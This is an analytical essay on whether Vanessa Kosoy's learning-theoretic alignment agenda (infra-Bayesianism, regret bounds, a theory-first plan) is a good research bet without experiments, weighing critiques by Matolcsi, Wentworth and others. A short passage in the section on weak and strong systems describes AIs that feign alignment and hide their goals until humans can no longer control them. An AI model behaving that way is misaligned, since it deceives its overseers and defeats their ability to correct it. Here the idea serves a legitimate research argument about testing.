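# Is the learning-theoretic alignment agenda a good research bet without experiments?

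## The learning-theoretic agenda, and what would count as testing it

The learning-theoretic agenda is a research programme in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems act on the goals people intend for them. Vanessa Kosoy set it out in 2018. She is trying to build a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents using statistical and computational learning theory, which studies how much data and computing time a learner needs. In her 2023 status report, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, she argues that such a theory would let researchers prove, within a mathematical model, that a given AI design is aligned. They would still have to convince themselves that the model's assumptions hold in the real machine, but she thinks this would be much better than relying on a chain of informal arguments, any of which may be wrong.

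The agenda has so far produced mostly mathematics. The first working implementation came only in 2026, and people disagree about how much that matters.

Kosoy went straight into industry after a bachelor's degree in mathematics and worked mostly on computer vision. She began alignment research around 2016, according to Daniel Filan, who interviewed her for his podcast AXRP in March 2021. She first did this research in her free time, and later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that was among the first to warn of catastrophe from AI, began paying her. The agenda followed in 2018. Late in 2020, she and Alex Appel, who writes online as Diffractor, published infra-Bayesianism, the agenda's main framework. By 2023, many readers mistook infra-Bayesianism for the whole agenda, which Kosoy gave as one reason for writing the status report.

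She and Appel also form the core of the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL). They were its only members when Kosoy, in *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, asked for money to hire a third researcher. CORAL was active by 2025. An introductory series that opens with *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* began as a MIRI commission and continued at CORAL, and its later parts date from that year. So "a decade" is a fair description of how long Kosoy has worked on alignment, but the agenda is eight years old and infra-Bayesianism is not quite six.

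Vanessa Kosoy told Will Petillo, in *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy*, that an agent is a system that has goals, learns models of the world it is in, and uses those models to make long-term plans. This definition covers humans and would also cover aliens. Her research tries to turn it into mathematics, starting from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent. AIXI treats every computer program as a possible description of its surroundings, gives shorter programs more weight, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer can run it, and Kosoy treats its defects as a list of problems to solve. Steven Byrnes, in *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, calls her method "desiderata-first" because she first looks for precise criteria that would make any algorithm safe if it met them, and then for an algorithm that provably meets them. The more popular approach starts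 with a promising algorithm and tries to make it safe.

### Regret, and where it goes wrong

Most of the criteria take the form of regret bounds. Regret is the reward that a learner forgoes because it did not know at the outset what world it was in. Write V(π, μ, T) for the total reward that a policy π (a complete rule for choosing actions) can expect over T steps in an environment μ. Then

regret of π in μ over T steps = V(π*, μ, T) − V(π, μ, T),

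where π* is the best policy for μ, the one that an agent would follow if it knew the environment from the start. A regret bound is a theorem that keeps this difference below a stated limit in every environment of a stated class. Suppose each step can earn at most one point and the limit is the square root of T. The learner then loses at most 10 points in 100 steps and at most 100 points in 10,000 steps, so its average loss falls from a tenth of a point per step to a hundredth. Learning theorists call a bound of this kind sublinear, and they take it as proof that the algorithm learns. Kosoy wants the guarantee for each environment separately, because an agent that does well on average over many possible worlds may still do badly in the one it inhabits.

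Some classes of environment allow no useful bound. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes two environments with the same two irreversible actions. In one, action A leads permanently to a good state and action B to a bad one; in the other, the outcomes are swapped. Suppose the good state gives a reward of 1 per step and the bad state gives 0. Over T steps, an agent that chooses A with probability p expects to lose (1 − p)T in one environment and pT in the other, so for any p the larger loss is at least T/2. Kosoy calls such irreversible moves traps. Her early answer was to let the agent hand some decisions to a human advisor. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* cites an earlier sublinear bound on loss for an agent that cannot see its own reward but may delegate to an advisor who can. The proof relied on the strong assumption that the advisor's most likely action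 is always the best one.

Even without traps, a simple world can take a long time to learn. Kosoy's example is a terminal that gives a reward only after the agent types a binary password, and that sends the agent back to the beginning after a wrong entry. A 20-digit password takes only 20 bits to describe, but there are 1,048,576 candidates, and the agent must try about half of them on average. This game rules out a bound on learning time that grows only modestly with the length of an environment's description.

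### An agent smaller than its world

Kosoy told Filan that virtually all theoretical work on reinforcement learning assumes realizability, meaning that the true environment is among the hypotheses the agent can consider. A Bayesian agent assigns probabilities to its hypotheses and revises them as evidence arrives, so it must start by giving the true environment a probability above zero. If it does, a theorem of Blackwell and Dubins shows that its predictions converge on what actually happens, as long as it sticks to its policy.

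Without realizability, the agent may predict tolerably well or badly. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* shows both outcomes with an agent that believes it is watching a coin of fixed but unknown bias. It estimates the chance of heads by Laplace's rule, (heads seen + 1) / (flips seen + 2). If heads and tails strictly alternate, the estimate settles at 1/2, which misses the pattern but is a tolerable approximation. If the sequence instead runs one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, with each run twice as long as the last, the estimate swings back and forth forever, and each error lasts longer than the one before. For example, after seven flips the agent has seen five heads and puts the chance of another at 2/3, but the next eight flips are all tails.

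An agent smaller than its world is not justified in assuming realizability, which means that one of its hypotheses describes the world exactly. The agent must be able to compute what each hypothesis predicts, so each hypothesis must take less computation to run than the agent does. But the world contains the agent, and usually other agents and machines too, so an exact description of the world takes more computation to run than the agent and cannot be one of its hypotheses. Kosoy gave Filan a second argument, based on self-reference, that an agent with a perfect prediction of its own next action could read the prediction and do the opposite.

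One reader of *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* doubted that a learner always needs to simulate what it learns about. For example, a hidden function might take any network of points and lines and return either the size of the largest group of points that are all joined to each other, or the size of the largest group in which no two are joined. Both numbers are intractable to compute for big networks, but a learner that can choose its question can find out which one the function returns by presenting n points with every pair joined. The answer will be n in the first case and 1 in the second. Someone replying in the same discussion accepted the example but called such cases contrived, and thought it extremely implausible that anyone could specify a class of hypotheses that was feasible to learn and also contained an exact description of the real universe. This is a sensible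 judgement about the classes people can build, but it is weaker than a theorem.

### A coin with an uncertain bias

Infra-Bayesianism drops the requirement that a hypothesis describe everything. Kosoy and Appel borrowed from the older field of imprecise probability the idea that a belief can be a credal set, which is a closed convex set of probability distributions. Convex means that any mixture of two members is also a member, and closed means that the set includes its boundary. Such a set can express Knightian uncertainty, to which one cannot reasonably assign probabilities. The agent chooses actions by the maximin rule, taking the option whose worst expected result across the set is best.

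Suppose we know only that a coin's chance of heads, p, is between 0.4 and 0.6. The credal set is that interval. Someone offers a bet that wins $10 on heads and loses $9 on tails, so its expected value in dollars is 10p − 9(1 − p), or 19p − 9. A Bayesian who spreads belief evenly over the interval uses the average, p = 0.5, values the bet at 50 cents and accepts. The maximin agent uses the worst case, p = 0.4, values the bet at minus $1.40 and refuses, because refusing is worth $0.

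The maximin agent still accepts some bets. If the loss on tails drops to $5, the bet is worth $1 even at p = 0.4, and both agents take it. The maximin agent behaves more oddly when someone offers the original bet along with its mirror image, which wins $10 on tails and loses $9 on heads. Alone, the mirror bet is also worth minus $1.40 to this agent, this time because p might be 0.6. Together the two bets pay $1 however the coin lands, so the agent accepts the pair. A Bayesian values a package at exactly the sum of its parts, but a maximin agent can value it at more, as it does here because no single value of p is worst for both bets.

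With an ordinary coin, this caution seems to give up expected winnings. It makes more sense when something can predict the agent. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* describes a powerful predictor, Omega, with two yes-or-no questions, each equally likely to have either answer. Omega asks one of them. The player can pass or answer, winning $1.10 if right and losing $1 if wrong. Bob, a Bayesian, thinks he has an even chance of being right, so he values the bet at 5 cents. But Omega knows how he will answer and picks a question he will get wrong whenever there is one. Bob wins only if he would have been right on both, which happens one time in four, so he loses 47.5 cents a round on average. To avoid this loss while remaining a Bayesian, he would have to believe that his answer affects the truth. Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, includes every way Omega might choose in her credal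 set. Each possible bet then has a negative worst-case expected value, so she passes.

An agent with one enormous credal set would pass on nearly everything. Infra-Bayesian agents therefore hold many credal sets as rival hypotheses, give each an ordinary prior weight, and are pessimistic only inside each one:

value of a policy = sum over hypotheses of (weight × worst expected reward within that hypothesis).

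Kosoy gave Filan the example of an infinite string of bits. One hypothesis might say that every second bit is zero and leave the rest open. If the real string fits this pattern, the agent can learn the pattern and use it to gain reward, even if no computer could predict the other bits. The benchmark for regret also changes, from the best reward in a known environment to the best reward that a policy could guarantee across the whole credal set. Kosoy and Appel also had to generalise credal sets, because an agent that simply updates every distribution in the set can abandon the plan it made beforehand.

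### Three kinds of experiment

People who ask for tests of all this may have very different experiments in mind.

In a toy test, someone programs the theory's agent and runs it in a small simulation, perhaps a repeated version of the coin bet in which an adversary sets p. The test could reveal problems that a theorem doesn't rule out. The algorithm might be too slow to use, the constants in its regret bound might be so large that the bound is still meaningless after a thousand steps, or the agent might be too cautious to achieve anything. A test may also expose an error in a proof, though it can't refute a correct theorem. It could also check Kosoy's claim that infra-Bayesian agents learn to do well in repeated rounds of Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor puts a million dollars in one box only if it expects the agent not to take a second box containing a thousand dollars.

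A model test checks a prediction about trained neural networks, and so bears on whether the theory describes the systems that companies build. In a comment under *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, the writer, apparently Kosoy, claims that any reasonable reinforcement learning algorithm, including one built on deep neural networks, must have vanishing regret relative to some natural prior (a starting assignment of probabilities to hypotheses). The writer concedes that nobody yet knows how to describe the right prior or the rate. Until someone does, no experiment could refute the claim, because a mismatch would show only that someone had tried the wrong prior. If the claim specified a prior and a rate, training runs could contradict it, but that would only partly damage the agenda. Kosoy told Petillo that her theory might combine with a future theory of deep learning, lead to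 entirely new algorithms, or guide designers by analogy. A failed model test would most weaken the hope of a combined theory, and would not affect the prospect of new algorithms.

The most ambitious test is a protocol test, which tries an alignment protocol on a capable system. An alignment protocol is a specified procedure for building or training an AI so that it acts on its users' values. The agenda's candidate is computational superimitation (COSI), which Kosoy's group hopes the theory will eventually justify. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes a forerunner, Physicalist Superimitation. A trial could refute the assumptions that connect the mathematics to the world, such as the assumption that an AI can get enough information to learn human values in a practical amount of time. Success would be harder to interpret, because a protocol that works on one system may fail on a stronger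 one. Nobody can run the trial until the protocol is precise enough to program.

Proponents and critics of the agenda disagree about what the shortage of such tests means. Proponents say that theory has to come first. Kosoy told Petillo that without an underlying theory one cannot reliably extend measurements of current systems to future ones, and that researchers can study algorithms as mathematical objects even where they lack data. Critics take the shortage as a sign of low progress and doubt that more theorems will bring a usable method closer. The shortage itself need not be in dispute, since Kosoy acknowledged to Petillo that her kind of research has little contact with experiments. She said she planned to create an experimental group to work closely with her but had not yet got around to it. In 2023 she rated the progress as pretty good for the hours people had put in, with most of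 the work still to do.

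## Kosoy's plan to finish the theory before the experiments

Proponents who say theory has to come first are following a plan that Kosoy (2023) set out in *AI Alignment Metastrategy*. She uses "strategy" for a broad approach to the technical problem, such as building an AI that learns its users' values, and "metastrategy" for a way of arriving at a working solution in time. Her own metastrategy, which she calls conservative, has five steps.

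The first step is to stop, as far as possible, all work on AI capabilities outside the plan. Researchers then develop the mathematical theory of agents until they can propose alignment protocols with high confidence. Ideally, they order the problems so that results directly useful for building more capable AI come as late as possible. Third, they test the theory in ways that would carry little risk if it contained an error or its assumptions failed in practice. If a test reveals a problem, they go back to the theory. Otherwise, they move on to slightly more ambitious tests until they can deploy what Kosoy calls an AI defense system, which would stop other people from building unaligned AI or disable any they had built.

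The plan includes many experiments, but they begin only when the theory can support a protocol, and in 2023 Kosoy thought that was still a long way off. She sees the main danger as someone outside the plan building an unaligned transformative AI (one powerful enough to remake society) before the defense system is ready. Her first step should prevent this, but a small group of mathematicians can't force an industry to stop. She told Petillo that policies to delay AI development would only provide more time, and that working on theory was the most important use of it. At that point, she expected AI that could threaten humanity to be several decades away.

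### The rival plans

Kosoy compares her plan with three others. One is the incrementalist plan, which is roughly what relatively safety-conscious people at leading AI companies say they are doing. Developers find an advance in capability by any means, including trial and error. They align the new system, check the result with tests and interpretability tools (methods for examining a network's internal workings), and try again if the check fails. They repeat this process with further advances until they can deploy a defense system.

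She thinks this plan has three faults that make one another worse. First, secrets leak, so less careful developers can build on each advance before anyone has aligned it. She compares the approach to gain-of-function research, in which biologists make a pathogen more dangerous in order to study it. Second, developers lack a good way to measure alignment. As far as she can tell, companies treat a model as aligned when it follows their intentions closely enough to sell. Interpretability tools might do better, but without a theory or some other reliable measure, nobody could be sure that they worked. Third, progress may come in jumps, and a new design could make existing alignment methods useless, leaving its developers with a powerful system that they don't know how to align.

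Kosoy admits that theoretical results can leak too. But someone still has to turn a theorem into a working system, and she expects the risks to be easier to foresee when a capability rests on solid theory. She therefore thinks her plan would suffer less than the incrementalist one if the halt failed.

The transhumanist plan, which she attributes to MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, is to make some people much more intelligent and leave the problem to them. Kosoy thinks that enhancing adults is harder than alignment, that embryo selection is too slow, and that enhancement might change people's values in ways nobody would notice. But since it wouldn't advance AI, she could imagine people pursuing it alongside her plan. Her last category, the Butlerian plan, is to postpone transformative AI indefinitely. Someone would then have to build a defense system without such AI, which she thinks is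 probably much harder than alignment, and humanity would give up enormous benefits.

One commenter listed about ten other proposals that fit these categories badly, and asked Kosoy to criticise the conservative plan as closely as she had criticised its rivals. The request is fair because her post gives far more space to the faults of incrementalism than to the case for theory.

### The argument for theory first

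From the post and the interview one can assemble an argument with four premises:

1. Tests on weak AI systems may not carry over to much stronger ones.
2. A failed test on a strong enough system may be irreversible.
3. Without a theory, researchers cannot tell which test results will carry over.
4. Some theoretical results would help people build more capable AI, so researchers should reach those results as late as possible.

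The conclusion is that researchers should develop the theory before they try alignment protocols on capable systems.

Even if all four premises are true, a suitable theory may not exist. Kosoy's research agenda explicitly assumes that experiments alone cannot guarantee alignment, that the guarantee must come from a mathematical theory, and that the best candidate is a theory of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by acting and receiving rewards. Most alignment researchers accept that experiments aren't enough, but they disagree about the mathematics. Many would welcome theorems that guarantee alignment but doubt that anyone can prove them. Kosoy answers in *AI Alignment Metastrategy* that a competent civilisation would at least make a serious attempt before trying something else. That is a reason to do some of this research, but it doesn't make the research more likely to succeed.

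### Weak systems and strong ones

A measured trend may not continue. Kosoy told Petillo that a system's behaviour may go through a phase transition with no sign of it in earlier measurements, and that developers may switch to quite different algorithms. Her post also describes AIs that cooperate because they know people can still control them, and stop cooperating when people no longer can, which could happen even if capabilities improved smoothly throughout.

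Suppose a company tests ten models, each stronger than the last, and all ten behave well. We would expect this result whether the models share their developers' goals or are hiding different goals until they can act on them. By Bayes' rule, test results change the odds between two explanations only if they are more likely under one than the other. Here they are equally likely under both, so the odds stay the same, and ten more tests of the same kind would not help.

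Much of the history of deep learning counts against finishing the theory first. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023) points out that almost all progress in the field has come from experiment, often through crude tricks and intuition, and predicts that people will align deep learning systems the same way. It was criticizing Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's alignment team and had turned to highly mathematical work, but the point applies equally to Kosoy. This history shows that trial and error can keep working while systems become much stronger. But although researchers can usually see whether a trick has made a model more capable, they can't see whether it has made a model aligned if the model is pretending to be aligned while it waits for a chance to act.

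On irreversible failures, Kosoy told Petillo that "once everyone is dead, the trial is over". She accepts that companies will eventually patch today's faults, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its rules), at least well enough to make money. Her premise covers only systems strong enough to cause a global catastrophe. Nobody knows exactly where that threshold lies, and her own plan has to cross it, because its last step is to run more and more ambitious tests until someone deploys a very powerful system. By then, she would have a theory that predicted success as well as a run of passed tests.

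### The streetlight

If tests on weak systems are poor evidence about strong ones, it is odd that so many alignment researchers spend their time on such tests. John Wentworth (2024) tried to explain this in *The Field of AI Alignment* by comparing the field to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there.

Wentworth imagines two newcomers to the field. Alice spends a few months on the problem of getting an AI to reveal what it knows when the evidence that people can see is misleading. She correctly decides that she is getting nowhere and moves to policy-related work. Bob works on debate, in which AIs argue opposite sides before a judge. He gets some small results, so he continues, and funders keep paying him. Over time the field fills with people like Bob, whether or not their problems matter. Wentworth also thinks that individual researchers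 avoid a problem when they can see no way to start on it, and then find reasons for doing something easier. He would like to recruit people with roughly the technical skill of a physics postdoc and have them form a community mostly separate from the existing field.

He admits that this process would favour easy problems even if they were the right ones. So the process can't show that the easy problems are the wrong ones. He assumes they are and refers readers to other essays for the argument. The process could also affect theorists, because a theorem about a simple case is a tangible result, much like Bob's. Kosoy told Petillo that her forthcoming paper dealt with a very simple special case in which she had got precise bounds. Theorists have good reasons to begin with simple cases, but experimenters can give the same reasons.

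Many commenters on *The Field of AI Alignment* disagreed with it. One held almost the opposite view. He or she called theoretical work on the supposedly hard problems a castle in the clouds, and thought the field's worst mistake had been waiting so long to experiment with real models. The commenter also objected that theorists sometimes give their agents infinite computing power, or draw a strict boundary between an agent's decisions and the outside world. Someone else answered that ordinary machine learning theory makes the same simplifications, and that the agent theorists were the ones trying to remove the boundary. The objection applies more to AIXI than to infra-Bayesianism, because Kosoy and Appel started from the problem of an agent that is smaller than its world.

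Leo Gao, another commenter, compared Wentworth with the older language researchers who insisted that neural networks were learning only the surface of language. For a long time, he wrote, people dismissed simply making models bigger as a shortcut, and a paper on how performance improves with scale went almost unnoticed when it came out, but scaling turned out to be important. The writer of a reply, apparently Wentworth, made an exception for interpretability, and thought it might plausibly handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as long as it seemed to have.

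Another reply warned that a determined theorist can spend years on a problem that doesn't matter or an approach that cannot work. Theorists often disagree about which problems are the hard ones, so most of their views must be wrong. Christiano, for example, once published a list of 27 disagreements with Yudkowsky. The commenter guessed that misdirected theoretical work had done as much damage in alignment as streetlighting. This is a real worry for the agenda, because a researcher who postpones experiments has fewer chances to discover that they chose the wrong problem.

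### What a theory adds

Kosoy best illustrates the purpose of theory with an example from climate science. Physics explains why carbon dioxide warms the planet. If scientists had only a correlation between carbon dioxide and temperature, she told Petillo, people could argue forever that something else was causing the warming. She thinks AI is now in roughly this position. If a theory showed that most learning systems pick up unintended goals in a particular way, and researchers then saw this happen in real models, a company would find it much harder to dismiss the behaviour as a bug it would soon fix.

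But a theory doesn't remove the need to extrapolate. A safety theorem has the form "if assumption A holds, the system is aligned". Researchers can check A on small systems, but they must still judge whether it will hold in a large one. This is better than extrapolating from good behaviour directly if A is more stable than good behaviour. For example, making the AI cleverer won't falsify the assumption that a user's brain obeys known physics, but the assumption that training has produced the kind of agent the theorem describes may well fail.

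Kosoy told Petillo that because physics is already well understood, it is very plausible that researchers could answer all the questions without new data, though she would still use data to speed up the work. Her own account of deep learning gives some reason for doubt. Theorems show that, for arbitrary data, no algorithm can feasibly find the right answer, even when the network can express it exactly. Yet networks learn from text, sound and images, so the real world must have some helpful property, perhaps that it is made of parts that can be studied separately. Nobody has described this property mathematically. Engineers trained networks and found that they could learn from such data. Kosoy's theory has to explain this kind of fact, because it needs a prior that covers a wide range of real phenomena and still allows efficient learning.

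The deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun made a similar point about history in 2017, in a post that one commenter quoted under *The Field of AI Alignment*. Ali Rahimi had compared machine learning to alchemy in a conference talk, and LeCun replied that inventions have almost always come before the theory that explains them: the telescope before optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics, the aeroplane before aerodynamics. In all of these cases, engineers could fail and try again. If a boiler exploded, others could build a better one. The examples therefore don't show that it would be safe to build a superhuman AI first and understand it later, but they do suggest that theorists benefit from having a working machine to explain.

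Theorists also need a way to know whether they are on the right track. Another participant in the same discussion complained that this kind of theory lacks reliable feedback, and quoted Connor Leahy's view that people are very bad at long chains of abstract reasoning without regular contact with reality. Other mathematicians can find mistakes in a proof, but they can't tell from it whether the definitions are the ones that matter for AI. *Is theory good or bad for AI safety?* observes that mathematicians and physicists have built up a shared sense of what good theory looks like, and of when to stop looking for foundations and start calculating. AI researchers have to rebuild that sense from scratch because the field and its tools have changed so quickly.

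### Engineering without proofs

A commenter on *AI Alignment Metastrategy* thought that Kosoy had conflated taking longer with relying on mathematics. Machine learning, AI design, computer science and psychology seemed most useful to this commenter, and people in these fields use mathematics without depending heavily on problems that they can state and prove rigorously. The commenter also doubted that anyone could work mathematically from atoms up to human values and end with something a programmer could implement.

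Someone replied by asking whether this lack of rigour meant that these fields could already produce a safe AI or that they were too immature to do so. The commenter agreed that other fields' practices couldn't settle the question, but saw no evidence for the mathematical approach either, only intuitions and preferences.

The objection works well against anyone who insists on a complete proof, but Kosoy asks for less. She told Petillo that well-supported conjectures might be enough, as they are in cryptography, and that designers could also work by analogy. Her example is deep Q-learning, a method for training neural networks through rewards, which resembles a simpler algorithm that mathematicians do understand. Engineers who work without proofs also have a long record of failures to learn from. Bridge builders know how much extra strength to add partly because earlier bridges fell. Nobody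 has such a record for AI systems much more capable than people, and creating one would require failures that nobody wants.

The same commenter also argued that less rigorous approaches probably have better odds, because Yudkowsky, who first made the case for mathematics, now thinks that even the best version of it is more than 99% likely to fail. That conclusion doesn't follow from Yudkowsky's estimate, since he also thinks that starting again with better mathematics is the best approach. It depends instead on the commenter's separate claim that the arguments against the alternatives are weak, and the commenter conceded that nobody yet knows how hard it is to align a deep network.

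Kosoy also thinks a competent civilisation would pretty clearly choose her plan, since it seems to her the only one that leads to a good long-term outcome without unnecessary risk. The commenter replied that this assumes a civilisation with roughly utilitarian values that cares a great deal about the distant future. Suppose, for illustration, that waiting 20 years would cut the risk of extinction from 10% to 5%. With 8 billion people alive, that would save 400 million of them on average. But about 60 million people die each year, so 1.2 billion would die during the wait. If advanced AI could have saved a third of them, as many lives would be lost by waiting as saved. A civilisation that counted only the living might then reasonably decide not to wait, though one that also counted future generations would still wait.

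Kosoy says the claim is suggestive but doesn't prove that her plan is the best one for people worried about AI today. A competent civilisation would have taken the first step, but researchers who go slowly while others race ahead delay their own work without gaining the extra time. Taking longer and relying on mathematics are also separate choices, as the commenter noticed, so even a civilisation that waited could spend some of those 20 years on careful experiments.

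### Which experiments have to wait

The argument for theory first gives good reasons to want a theory before anyone trusts a very capable system, but almost none to finish the theory before running any experiments.

A toy test such as the repeated coin bet checks whether a particular algorithm learns to bet well in a reasonable time, so nobody has to extend the result to a superhuman system. If the algorithm fails, it loses only simulated dollars. The programmer doesn't have to wait for a theory either, because the regret bound already exists and is the reason for running the test.

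The remaining worry is that experiments could advance AI capabilities. Kosoy takes this seriously enough that she declined to speculate to Petillo about what would make AI more powerful. She counts the steps between a theorem and a working system as protection, and programming a proved algorithm does remove one of them. But once a theorem is public, anyone can program its algorithm, so a result that is too dangerous to try in a small simulation was probably too dangerous to publish.

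Kosoy doesn't reject such experiments. She told Petillo that theory and experiment should ideally inform each other, and that she would already like to see experiments on some questions. She apparently also wrote, in a reply to Wentworth, that avoiding the streetlight effect requires both mathematical theory and experiments designed to test what the theorists propose. She also thought that extra effort should go into theory, because it had fallen behind and the field had too few theorists. That is a sensible way to divide scarce labour, since in a group with a core of two, programming takes time away from proofs. But the argument rests on a shortage of labour, and a grant for one programmer would answer much of it.

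Model tests have to wait for a different reason. The theory has not yet yielded a definite prediction about trained networks. Once it does, researchers could test that prediction on small networks at little risk. The full argument applies only to protocol tests on capable systems, and Kosoy wants a much more developed theory before anyone builds an AI based on COSI.

Kosoy told Petillo that the people working on singular learning theory were in much closer contact with experiments than she was, and that this was good. The theory uses geometry to study how models such as neural networks learn.

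## A 2023 review by a researcher who spent three months on the agenda

In early 2023, Kosoy estimated that only three people fully understood the posts that introduced infra-Bayesianism. David Matolcsi didn't claim to be one of them, but he knew the material better than most critics. He had trained in pure mathematics and had just spent three and a half months working under Kosoy on a fellowship from SERI MATS, a programme for new alignment researchers. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* (2023) explains the part he understood best, and a less technical post, *A mostly critical review of infra-Bayesianism*, sets out his general doubts.

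He wrote the review for people thinking of joining the agenda, and on the whole he advised them not to. He wrote that anyone drawn to its questions should first try to answer them independently and study infra-Bayesianism later. He had chosen the agenda because it was the most mathematical approach available, as had other mathematicians he met. In hindsight, he thought they had started with the tools they knew and looked for problems to use them on. He exempted Kosoy from this criticism because she had chosen questions she thought important and then built a theory for them, and he supported her continuing. A funder could therefore accept his advice to newcomers and still fund her work.

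### Napoleon's schoolteacher

Matolcsi began with the best case he could make for studying ideal agents. Minimax is a method of playing chess that considers every continuation and assumes that the opponent always finds the best reply. No computer can run it for a whole game, but we can prove that it never falls for scholar's mate, a four-move checkmate that catches beginners. Garry Kasparov and AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, play roughly like minimax, so we can expect them to avoid scholar's mate too. It would be much harder to reach this conclusion by looking at their neurons. If powerful AIs will approximate some ideal agent, we might similarly use theorems about that agent to predict their behaviour.

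Matolcsi accepted this in principle, but doubted that AIs would be close enough to the ideal by the time they became dangerous. He imagined that the first AIs able to defeat humanity would be about as capable as Napoleon and the nuclear weapons designer Edward Teller put together, with an immense capacity to copy themselves. Napoleon pursued his goals fairly consistently and sometimes changed his mind when he saw new evidence. He may have been a little more infra-Bayesian than Bayesian, since people prepare for the worst. But studying the difference between the two theories wouldn't have helped British generals predict his movements, or helped his schoolteacher bring him up as a peaceful citizen. Matolcsi expected the first transformative AI to be a similar but stranger jumble of rules of thumb.

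The two examples differ in how hard the task is. Scholar's mate is trivial for Kasparov, so he handles it as an ideal player would. Napoleon's campaigns were close to the limit of his abilities, where a person's habits and mistakes matter most. A theory of ideal agents should therefore predict an AI's behavior best on tasks it finds easy. Some safety questions may involve such tasks, such as whether a very capable system will notice an obvious way to cheat, but nobody has shown that most of them do.

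Kosoy conjectures that all sufficiently advanced minds eventually converge on one type, and her best guess at that type is infra-Bayesian physicalism, an extension of the framework. If she is right, Napoleon did not fit the type because his mind was not advanced enough. But Matolcsi's objection is about timing, and the conjecture does not specify how advanced a mind must be before the theory describes it well.

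Matolcsi considered two ways to close the gap. Developers might build the first transformative AI on principles they understood, but he expected opaque training methods to produce it sooner. Or a mathematical theory of deep learning might show that trained networks approximate the ideal agent. He was strongly in favour of such a theory but doubted that it would connect with the agenda, because he thought even a successful theory of the human brain would describe something very different from any ideal agent.

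This argument concerns how far real systems are from ideal agents, so more theorems about ideal agents cannot settle it. Tests on networks of increasing size might settle it, which is why the lack of experiments matters most for this part of Matolcsi's case.

### Results that outsiders wanted

Matolcsi also complained that the framework had produced surprisingly few results. He had assumed that the formulas in Kosoy's posts solved most of the problems listed at the top. Instead he found many definitions, some conjectures, and very rarely a proof that infra-Bayesian agents had a good property that AIXI lacked or that nobody could prove AIXI had. He still called the output pretty impressive, given that the problems were hard and basically two people had worked on them for a few years.

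He later conceded that it was somewhat unfair to say there were no results, and distinguished internal results from external ones. His example was complex analysis, the calculus of functions of complex numbers. Cauchy's integral formula, one of its central theorems, is an internal result because it is about the functions the subject studies. But mathematicians also used complex analysis to calculate the area under the bell curve and prove the prime number theorem, which describes how primes become rarer as numbers get larger. These are external results because people were interested in both questions before anyone invented complex analysis.

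Matolcsi thought that infra-Bayesianism had many internal results but few external ones, and that people overestimated the external ones. For example, a group of young researchers once asked him whether it was currently feasible to combine several competing scientific theories in a single infra-Bayesian model. He counted the work on Newcomb's problem as external, because someone who had never heard of infra-Bayesianism might ask how a learner could come to take only one box. Others dispute how much the framework contributes to solving that problem.

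Kosoy replied that the distinction depends on the question one starts with. To someone who cares only about prime numbers, most of complex analysis is internal. Her own question is what an intelligent agent is, and because infra-Bayesianism is supposed to be part of the answer, she thinks theorems about it are already somewhat external. She agreed that regret bounds for infra-Bayesian bandits (simple problems in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options resembling slot machines) were useful only as very simplistic toy models. But they might be necessary steps towards stronger bounds. She could imagine a bound so strong that any algorithm satisfying it would probably be a general intelligence, and she argued that surely nobody would call that bound internal. If "external" meant useful to existing commercial AI, she was comfortable with a programme that had only internal results for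 a long time.

Kosoy is right that the line can move, but nobody has proved anything like the bound in her last example. Until someone does, Matolcsi's test is useful to a funder, because a framework can generate new questions for its own researchers indefinitely.

Matolcsi's complaint supports critics who want experiments less than they might expect, because he was asking for theorems. A toy simulation of an infra-Bayesian agent would not have given him a new guarantee, but a proof could have. His complaint is also harder for Kosoy to answer than a demand for tests. She can respond to such a demand by saying that theory comes first, but that doesn't help if the theory itself is developing slowly.

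### Traps and priors

Matolcsi then listed AIXI's defects and asked which of them infra-Bayesianism repaired. He thought traps were the most serious. Depending on its prior, AIXI might believe that every action except one would kill it, and so repeat the safe action for the rest of its life without learning whether it was right, or it might confidently try everything and soon die. Infra-Bayesianism was not meant to solve this problem, and Kosoy's ideas for a separate theory of traps were still unexplored.

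The agenda had not yet addressed computability either. AIXI is impossible to run, and it would also learn extremely slowly because it considers so many hypotheses. An infra-Bayesian agent that could cope with a wide variety of situations would also need very many hypotheses. Matolcsi noted that solving this problem was not among Kosoy's first steps.

In the discussion under *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, Kosoy (the reply is evidently hers) called it natural to assume that some prior is both rich enough and practical to compute. She wrote that a version of AIXI's prior that limits computing time almost works, and is intractable "only" because some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find. Almost all computer scientists believe that such problems exist, so "only" understates the obstacle. Her better reason is that deep learning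 has succeeded in many domains. This is some evidence that a suitable prior exists, but weaker evidence that theorists will find it.

### What the guarantees rule out

Kosoy said on AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022) that she and Appel came up with infra-Bayesianism to solve non-realizability, where the true environment is not among the agent's hypotheses. The fairest way to judge the framework is on that problem, as Matolcsi did in his technical post.

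He first showed how weak the classical guarantees are. In his example, an agent chooses each turn between a free move and a costly one, which loses a point and achieves nothing. After each move it sees a 0 or a 1, which its moves do not affect. Its hypotheses all treat these digits as flips of a coin with some fixed bias. Suppose the agent's policy is to make the costly move for as long as the digits alternate 0, 1, 0, 1, and to switch permanently to the free move when the pattern breaks. If the coin is fair, the expected number of costly moves is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2, and no other bias makes it much higher. Two points are negligible over a long life, so the policy has very low regret under every hypothesis. But if the digits keep alternating, it loses a point every turn.

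Matolcsi admitted that this example feels contrived, since it is hard to see why any agent would follow such a policy. But a proof of good behaviour has to rule out silly policies, and this guarantee doesn't. Adding alternation to the list of hypotheses doesn't help much, because one can always build another silly policy around a pattern missing from the list.

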